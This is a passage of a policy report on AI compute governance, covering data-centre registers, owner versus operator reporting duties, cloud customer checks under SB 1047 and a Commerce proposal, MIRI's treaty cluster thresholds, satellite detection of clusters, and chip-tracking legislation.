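Britain's register would start with the least technical detail. Unless ministers added further items, an AI regulator would get only a list of operators and the people to contact, with no figure for estimating capacity. Ofcom's right to demand information wouldn't necessarily fill the gap, since it exists to check compliance with the security duties. The number of chips might be relevant to an inspection of cooling or backup power, but Ofcom would find it harder to justify asking about training runs.

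Some of the largest clusters might also be on another regulator's list. British law already regulates cloud computing services separately, and Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes a possible overlap when a cloud company runs data centres solely to provide its own services. Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude these data centres from the new category so that companies don't face two sets of duties for the same operation. The exclusion would be reasonable for cyber security, but an AI regulator would then have to combine two registers to find the country's main clusters.

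Despite these gaps, a power register listing every site above 25 MW would let officials send a short questionnaire about chips, networks and customers to operators that train no models themselves. The US survey of January 2024 could have missed these operators. The register would still omit clusters on undeclared sites, and finding those from their power use is a separate problem.

In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would have given the data-centre rules a direct role in AI safety. It would have let ministers take "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Regulations would have required operators of data centres used for AI to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. The government resisted the amendment, saying that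 "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". In October it tabled a narrower amendment of its own, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

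## Who has to report: owner, operator, landlord or customer

The 2023 US order required anyone who possessed a large cluster to report it. SB 1047 assigned customer checks to whoever operated one, and the British bill would regulate whoever runs the data centre. Those descriptions could fit three different companies in the case of Northgate's 8,000 chips, and real sites can be just as divided.

### The Abilene campus

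OpenAI uses the computing power of a very large campus at Abilene, Texas, but owns neither the chips nor the buildings. Crusoe (2025), which builds AI data centres, announced that it would fund the eight buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. Crusoe (2024) had said it would also operate the first two. According to The Decoder, the cloud company Oracle leases the site for 15 years. Press reports quoted by Siegler add that Oracle would buy about 400,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI.

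Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 2026, with 824 MW for the computing equipment. It puts their capacity at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or about 2 × 10²¹ OP/s at 8-bit speed, which is 20 times the US threshold. Each building exceeds the threshold on its own, so somebody would have had to report Abilene however the law drew the boundary of a cluster.

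The table treats the campus as if it fell within the territory of each law.

| Rule | Who has the duty | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Oracle, perhaps also OpenAI and Crusoe |
| Proposed US rule (2024) | A company acquiring, developing or coming into possession of it | The same |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The person that operates the cluster | Oracle, perhaps Crusoe |
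| EU energy reports | The owner or operator of the data centre | The joint venture or Crusoe |
| UK bill | The operator of the data centre | Crusoe |
| S. 5054 | The operator of the facility | Crusoe |

Oracle is the safest answer under the first three because it bought the chips and supplies the computing service. Whether OpenAI also possesses the cluster depends on its contract. A customer with exclusive use of whole buildings for years looks like a tenant, who normally possesses a rented flat even though the landlord owns it. A customer that buys hours on whichever machines are free looks more like a hotel guest, who does not possess the room.

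The word "developing" is just as vague. Crusoe designed each building to run up to 50,000 GB200s on a single network, so it arguably helped to develop a cluster. But it could also fairly say that it developed a building, which Oracle then turned into a cluster.

If Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe all reported the same site, an official who added up the forms would count three million H100-equivalents instead of one million. Asking each company to name the site and the other parties would solve this, but the four topics in the 2024 proposal did not include that question.

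Gaps in reporting are harder to notice, since nobody files a form. Suppose Harrow and a rival leasing firm each own 60,000 H100s, and Northgate connects all 120,000 into one network with a capacity of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ OP/s. If only owners had to report, nobody would have to report this network, because neither firm owns enough to cross the US threshold. A rule that covered operators would require Northgate to report it.

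### Owners on paper

The legal owner may also be little more than a lender. In October 2025 a subsidiary of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the first of three leases for AI chips with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The subsidiary sold the chips to Valor and leased them back for its own data centres. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reports that the payments will total nearly $20 billion. The auditor PwC refused to treat the deal as a sale because the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips, and instead treated it as a loan secured by them.

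Valor could count as having "acquired" the hardware, but the government would mostly learn from Valor's report who was owed money. PwC's question of who controls the asset is a better basis for a register than legal title. A law that used it would still have to define control, because at Abilene Oracle chooses the customer and OpenAI chooses which computing jobs to run.

The user of a cluster can also change much faster than its owner. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and in May it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a competing AI developer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity there and at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model. Either side can end the agreements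 with 90 days' notice.

A register of owners would have shown no change at Colossus 1. Under the 2024 proposal, Anthropic might have had to report that it had come into possession of a cluster, if its contract was more like a tenant's than a hotel guest's. SpaceX would have had no new activity to report.

### How much hardware the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the world's AI computing power went to five leading developers at the end of 2025. The best evidence concerns OpenAI, which disclosed that its rented data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100-equivalents using the specifications of NVIDIA's chips and servers and an assumed mix of chip generations. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud computing spending of $16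 billion by plausible hourly prices gave a broadly similar result.

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its own power figures |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo putting it at 1.4 gigawatts, and about 500,000 at one Amazon campus |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | About 550,000 at its two Memphis sites |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statement that about half its AI computing goes to its cloud business |
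| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

Epoch AI needed a world total to turn these figures into shares. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore used 20 to 30 per cent of the total, and the Google and Meta laboratories used about another 15 per cent. Together, the five probably used less than half.

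Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The figures for Google and Meta are the weakest because both companies also use AI chips for tasks such as recommending content. The conclusion that the five used under half could still be true despite fairly large errors in any one row, though a longer installation delay would bring their share closer to half.

A reporting duty that applied only to these five developers would therefore have missed most of the world's AI hardware. Smaller language-model companies, firms that run freely downloadable models, and users in fields such as robotics and biology probably account for much of the rest.

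Requiring owners to report would cover nearly all AI computing power, but OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly appear, because they mostly rent from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google, which owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, would be one very large entry, even though roughly half of its share served its cloud business. An owners' register would also have to list major users to show who could train a powerful model.

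Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that OpenAI now preferred long leases to building its own data centres, which would keep it off a register of owners. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to grow faster than the industry. If their joint share starts at 20 per cent and they grow a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. A reporting duty on developers would then cover much more of that total.

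### Operators who must know their customers

SB 1047 would have made the operator responsible for finding out who its large customers were. Section 22604 of the bill's final text applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027 that meant, in the main, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator needed written procedures to:

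- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- check the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the cluster, with dates and times;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
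- be able to promptly shut down any hardware the customer was using to train or run models.

The operator had to be able to shut down the computing resources a customer was using, but section 22604 did not specify when to do so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes an earlier version in which the shutdown duty covered only hardware used to train a covered model. The final version was much broader because it included ordinary inference. It also dropped a requirement for operators to publish uniform prices.

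An operator would sometimes have struggled to tell whether a customer had reached the limit of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose Northgate had 110,000 H100s and a customer rented 10,000 of them month by month. At 40 per cent utilisation, the customer would need about 292 days to reach the limit, and the bill did not specify whether Northgate should add up the operations from separate months.

The bill also had a gap just below its cluster threshold. 90,000 H100s have a 16-bit capacity of slightly less than 10²⁰ OP/s, so their operator would have had no duties under section 22604. A customer renting all of them could have reached 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. The customer would have had duties as the model's developer, but nobody would have had to check whether it met them.

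The fines for operators were small: up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for later ones and no more than $10 million in total for related violations. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At an assumed $2 an hour, the operator would earn $140 million, so the maximum first fine would be about 0.04 per cent of that revenue. Courts could also award damages or order an operator to comply, which might have worried a large cloud company more than the fines.

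### The federal proposal on foreign customers

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed a different kind of customer check. It would apply to American companies that rent out basic computing resources on which customers run their own software, a business known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The main worry was that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to others.

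The proposed rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* would have required a provider to find out whether each customer and its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner is a person who controls the customer or holds at least 25 per cent of it. If all were American, the rest of the rule would not have applied. Otherwise, the provider would have had to verify their identities, collect contact and payment details, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. Foreign resellers of the service would have had to run the same checks.

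A second part would have required providers to tell the department when a foreign customer's purchase could allow the customer to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyber attacks. The department planned to define the technical conditions for such a model separately.

The proposal was much broader than SB 1047 in that its identity checks had no minimum size and covered even free trials. But it was also much narrower, because an American laboratory could have rented a million chips without being affected. The department had relied on the President's powers to deal with foreign threats in a declared emergency, which limited the proposal's reach.

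It also looked only at the customer who signed the contract. Suppose Tern was a foreign company, and Marlow, the American insurer, rented Northgate's cluster and hired Tern to train a model on it. Northgate would have checked Marlow and found it American. Tern would have been neither Northgate's customer nor an owner of Marlow, so the training run could have gone unreported.

Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule, which AGORA lists as proposed but not enacted. The AI reports were based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The identity checks are based on Executive Order 13984 of 2021, which is part of the response to an emergency over foreign cyber attacks, and a later presidential notice on GovInfo continues that emergency. Commerce could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the AI reports.

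### Cloud companies as a check on developers

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposed in 2024 that the US extend customer checks to American customers who use computing power on the scale needed for the most advanced models. In it, Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a cloud company: protecting models and data from theft, recording who used how much computing power, verifying what customers had told the authorities, and in some cases cutting off a customer who broke the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments. An airline, for example, keeps passenger records, checks identities and can refuse boarding.

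The proposal would explicitly apply the same requirements to AI companies that train models in their own data centres. SB 1047's operator duties would have applied only where there was a customer, so they would not have covered a company using its own cluster.

A cloud company that checks customers' work might learn trade secrets or personal information. Heim and colleagues reply that the company could do basic checks with the billing and technical data it already has, without access to the customer's code or data. It would need that access to check more detailed claims, such as what data went into a model, unless new techniques let customers prove those claims without revealing the rest.

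The objection is stronger against the federal proposal than against the other two. SB 1047 and the plan by Heim and colleagues concern customers with computing bills of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, few of whom are private individuals. SB 1047 also let operators accept a company's contact details instead of an employee's. The federal rule would have collected names, addresses and payment details from foreign customers of every size. The i2Coalition (2024), an industry group, complained that the rule's definition of IaaS could cover almost any internet service where users enter information.

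Foreign customers might also take their business elsewhere. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, warned that the proposal could make the US government appear to be interfering with foreign users of American clouds. ITIF also wanted more public evidence that identity checks would reduce cyber attacks. An earlier round of comments, in 2021, was more favourable than these two. Most of the companies and groups that responded expected costs but generally supported verifying customers' identities. Some doubted that the checks would stop skilled attackers, who could evade them.

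A customer could stay below a provider's limit by buying from several providers. In the earlier example of a training run spread over four clusters, each cluster could belong to a different company, which would see only a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory would need very fast links between the four sites to train one model at all of them at once, which the providers might notice.

Training at one provider after another is much simpler. Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can restart it after a fault. A developer could do half the run at one company, copy the saved files to another and continue there. A 10 Gbit/s connection would transfer even 10 terabytes of files in a little over two hours. Each company would see about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and could truthfully say that its customer had not used enough to train a covered model.

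Records kept separately by each provider would not reveal this. Someone, most likely a government office, would have to receive reports on customers well below the 10²⁶ limit and combine the records. Reporting at that level would cover many more customers and make the privacy objection harder to answer. The office would also have to recognize when several subsidiaries belong to one customer, and the federal proposal's rules on beneficial owners would help with that.

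### Duties that depend on company size

Under several recent laws and proposals, whether a company is covered depends on its finances as well as its models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Ted Lieu drafted in July, would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company would have duties if it operated such a system, offered it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

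The company would have to be able to stop the system and cut off users, and it would have to report dangerous incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

The size of training run that meets the $100 million test depends on the hourly price of chips. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million H100-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI reports that hourly prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. After a rise of that size, the same money would buy about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a smaller training run on the same chips would reach the limit.

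A company that develops no models could still fall under the bill. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and could qualify if it earned enough from them. A company that only rents out chips would not qualify, because its income comes from hardware. Northgate could earn billions in rent and have no duties under the bill. The bill also would not require Oracle or Crusoe to be able to cut off a model at Abilene if OpenAI failed to do so. SB 1047 would have required an operator in Oracle's position to have that ability. The bill would also not cover a laboratory that kept a powerful model entirely for its own use.

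New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large developers of frontier models. According to a November 2026 article in The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York has opened a register for these developers. A cloud company or landlord that develops no frontier models would not be on it, regardless of its revenue or how many chips it held.

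Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. The legislation is also aimed at frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A company that only owned or rented out the chips would seem to have no duties of its own, although officials might need its help to confirm that a blocked run had stopped.

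## Proposals to register or license small clusters, and how they could be checked

A threshold of 100,000 chips or $500 million in revenue affects only a few very large companies. Three proposals would also cover clusters small enough for a university department to own. All three respond to the fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they would regulate hardware mainly to enforce limits on how far anyone may train or run a model.

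### Three proposals in H100s

MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest threshold, 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would have to register larger clusters with an international body and keep them in facilities that inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues kept this threshold in the version they presented at a 2026 conference.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti and colleagues first published in 2024, is meant to deal with the risk of extinction for at least 20 years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare its thresholds with those of other plans. They report that the plan would require a licence from 10¹⁷ OP/s and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹ OP/s.

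In the appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes that any cluster with fast links and a capacity of 10¹⁸ operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive data from the chips and approve each further block of computation. If it withheld approval, the chips would stop.

Aguirre also proposes a limit of 10²⁰ OP/s, which Koopmanschap and Barten list in the same row as the 10¹⁹ ban in *A Narrow Path*. However, *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, applies Aguirre's limit to the speed at which an AI system produces its outputs. Under this limit, a company could own a million H100s as long as no single system used more than about 101,000 of them at full speed.

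The table converts the thresholds into H100s at 16-bit speed. The prices use MIRI's figure of about $500,000 for 16 chips in 2025.

| Threshold | H100s | Approximate price | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ OP/s (MIRI) | 16 | $500,000 | Registration, and monitoring in a declared facility |
| 10¹⁷ OP/s (*A Narrow Path*) | about 101 | $3 million | Licence |
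| 10¹⁸ OP/s (Aguirre) | about 1,010 | $32 million | Regular remote permission |
| 10¹⁹ OP/s (*A Narrow Path*) | about 10,100 | $320 million | Prohibition |
| 10²⁰ OP/s (Aguirre) | about 101,000 | $3.2 billion | No AI system may run this fast |

The ban at 10¹⁹ OP/s would affect many existing sites. OpenAI's campus at Abilene has about 100 times that capacity, so its owners would have to break it up or switch most of it off.

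### Why MIRI chose 16 chips

MIRI's draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cluster threshold is supposed to stop people from reaching the banned level on unmonitored hardware.

Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations per second, or 7.9 × 10¹⁵ at 50 per cent utilisation. At that utilisation, they would reach the monitored level of 10²² operations in about 15 days and the banned level of 10²⁴ in about four years.

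Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, which doubles the speed and halves both times. Their assumption fits the treaty better, because under the draft, every operation counts in full even in a shorter number format. So an owner of 16 unregistered chips, running them continuously, could break the monitoring rule in 7.3 days but would need two years to break the ban.

The draft's limit on further training is weaker. Anyone who starts with a model that predates the treaty may add no more than 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s would reach that total in 146 days at 16-bit speed or 73 days at 8-bit speed, so an owner could break the limit in a few months without owning enough hardware to have to register. This route is more realistic than a two-year run from scratch because developers have already released many powerful models for anyone to download.

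MIRI also had practical reasons for setting the threshold at 16. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be challenging to enforce, though they say the treaty's technical body might later have to reduce it to eight.

### Is the threshold far too low?

Sixteen H100s look harmless next to the largest training runs, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations when MIRI published its draft. At 16-bit speed and 50 per cent utilisation, the chips would need about 2,000 years to perform as many operations as one of those runs. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so a critic could argue for a much higher limit. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, and a delay of 50 years were long enough, the limit could be 64 H100s.

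MIRI says the cluster threshold has to fit its proposed training ban, which starts at 10²⁴ operations, 500 times fewer than the largest runs use. Sixty-four H100s would reach that limit in a year at 16-bit speed, or in six months at 8-bit speed. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, arguing that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, and that too high a limit could be disastrous. They put it slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art, to leave room for better training methods.

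This is a good defence of the 16-chip limit for anyone who accepts a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations. The ban is harder to defend, because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025 and MIRI does not claim that they were dangerous. If the ban applied only above 10²⁶ operations, regulators could allow clusters of 1,600 H100s and keep the same four-year delay.

The other two plans set stricter cluster thresholds relative to their own training bans. Both ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. At 50 per cent utilisation, a cluster just below Aguirre's threshold of 10¹⁸ OP/s would need about 63 years to perform that many, and one just below the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* would need more than 600.

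### What MIRI's register would contain

Under MIRI's draft, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster in its territory above the threshold, move them into declared facilities and send a register to the treaty's technical body. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days.

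They would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, even within one country, and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction. The 2024 US proposal had no such rules for sales and disposals.

Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move to monitored data centres. A university with three eight-chip servers, for example, might have to send them to one and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. It would still be a large change for a laboratory that handles confidential data on its own premises.

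An appendix to the draft has a more gradual timetable than the treaty text. The last column below uses MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit training and 50 per cent utilisation.

| Clusters larger than | Deadline for registration | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | 117 days |
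| 16 H100s | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the time needed to break the ban only for the smallest clusters in each group. A cluster of 50 H100s falls in the last group, so the authorities would have until the second year to find it, although it could reach 10²⁴ operations in 234 days. The timetable also conflicts with the 120-day limit in the treaty text, which makes no exception for small clusters.

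### How complete could a register be?

Most of the register would come from honest owners' reports. To know whether it was complete, a government would need evidence about owners who had not reported, and a treaty partner would need evidence about clusters the government might be hiding.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by purpose: preventing rule violations involving monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They then asked how small a facility could be before each kind of measure stopped working, and concluded that finding undeclared chips would become impractical first.

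Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for existing chips from Epoch AI's public data. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch AI's count of those.) Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

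The figure of one million is a rough judgement, but even a much smaller number of H100s would matter under a low threshold, because 17 are enough for a cluster that MIRI would register. A million could make up ten clusters of 100,000 or a single hidden cluster.

Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. The data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue held only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. A government could find more, because Epoch AI was looking for very large sites and used public sources such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. A tax office or police force could demand invoices and delivery records, and could inspect the buildings.

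### Finding clusters from outside

Satellite images are most useful for large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. With fewer chips, the cooling equipment and electricity use are more like those of an ordinary building.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Number of similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
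| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for the building's size | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than this |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to that of a hospital or hotel | Roughly 1,300 to 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other businesses |

The numbers of data centres are estimates from 2023 and are probably too low, because data on many company-owned and Chinese sites were missing. Electricity records alone would also not be enough to identify a data centre, even at 10 MW, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. An inspector would still have to visit.

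Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could mostly detect sites above 10 MW if nobody was trying to hide them. Their direct evidence is one small study from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Those four sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The study therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to show that the software is useless for small data centres. Software that could find 30 per cent of them would still miss all four about a quarter of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't report how often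 the software mistook other buildings for data centres, which would determine how many visits inspectors wasted.

The conclusion is still plausible, because the cooling equipment gives an independent reason to expect small sites to be harder to spot. Scher and colleagues at MIRI also think that detection gets harder as clusters get smaller. They think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100.

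Of the hardware thresholds in the three plans, only the 10¹⁹ ban in *A Narrow Path* is roughly high enough for satellites to check. Aguirre's threshold for remote permission corresponds to about 1 MW of H100s, and the other two are lower still. Newer chips make satellite checks harder, since a 10 MW site full of NVIDIA's Rubin chips has the computing power of 16,000 to 35,000 H100s.

All of this assumes that the owner is not hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their work as under-investigated.

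For small clusters, MIRI relies mostly on methods such as sales records, interviews with technicians, inspections, undercover operations against illegal dealers, and payments to owners who hand over their chips. Whistleblowers could report a cluster of any size, but fewer people would know about a small one. These methods would work best for a government searching its own territory. If the government itself was running the secret cluster, other countries would depend on their intelligence services and on the treaty's challenge inspections, which they could request at suspected sites.

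### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry would record each chip when it is made and track it through testing, packaging, assembly into a server, sale and installation. The entry would close only when someone certified that the chip had been destroyed. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations.

A regulator could compare such a registry with the owners' declarations. Suppose the registry shows that Harrow, the leasing firm from the earlier example, bought 8,000 H100s and delivered them to Pell's hall. If Northgate, which operates the cluster there, declares 7,200 chips, the regulator knows that 800 are unaccounted for and which serial numbers to look for. They might be spares in a storeroom. Without the registry, the regulator would have no reason to doubt the declaration.

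The registry would show how many chips exist and who received them. Owners or operators would still have to declare which chips share a network and who rents them, because a delivery address does not show either.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI's draft would place inspectors or other monitoring at the factories and halt production wherever tracking was impossible. China's growing chip industry is a partial exception, so a registry run only by the United States and its allies would have a large gap.

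Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to still work at low thresholds, because a factory can record a single chip as easily as a thousand. If every new chip entered the registry, governments would need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the scheme began.

The first search would be large, because about 20 million chips are already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even if newer ones soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Manufacturers' sales records for the past few years would help, but they trace chips only to the last legal buyer. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

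MIRI's draft also would not require formal registration of chips in small lots. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips to remain once the large clusters are registered. But if 1 per cent of 20 million chips remained unregistered, those 200,000 chips would be enough for about 12,000 clusters just above the threshold. To account for every chip, a registry would have to include small lots too.

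### Chips that report their own location

Some plans would rely on evidence from the chips themselves. In a common design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, there and back, can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This limit is often enough to identify the country, but not the building or the other chips in the cluster.

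Aguirre relies heavily on controls built into chips. He says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls, which he compares to the way a phone accepts only approved software. Koopmanschap and Barten found no measures in his essay for detecting hidden facilities. Omitting such measures would be reasonable if every chip stopped working without permission, since a hidden cluster would then be useless.

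MIRI is more doubtful, because owners of existing chips could decline to install the update and a determined government could probably defeat the security of today's hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state acting in secret. Until then, they want inspectors at the sites. Because their plan assumes that chips' reports about themselves are not yet reliable, it depends much more than Aguirre's on finding every cluster.

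### Chip-tracking legislation

The US Congress is close to passing a chip-tracking law, the Chip Security Act, though it is meant to stop smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, or that later change hands abroad. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. It could be a location signal from the chip, but the bill also accepts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who expects an audit could remove the evidence first, and argues for random or short-notice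 visits. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is fair because a "periodic" audit need not be a surprise.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled NVIDIA representatives telling him they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

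At the end of November, the company said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits.

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither chamber had passed the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the Act becomes law this month with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

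A separate bill would pay people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in May, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would produce some of the information a chip registry needs, but only for chips abroad. It sets no threshold for clusters and would not require owners to declare how they have connected their chips. If NVIDIA sold 100,000 chips to a company in Texas, none would need a tracking mechanism unless someone later exported them.

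## Keeping a hardware threshold up to date

Computers get faster and companies buy more of them, so a fixed threshold covers more hardware every year. US export officials have dealt with this problem since at least 1992, when the Commerce Department began to define high-performance computers by their speed and required a licence to export any computer above the threshold.

### Export limits on computers

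The department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limit rose. The figures in the table from 1996 on apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1992 limit |
|---|---|---|
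| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Some of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 limit.

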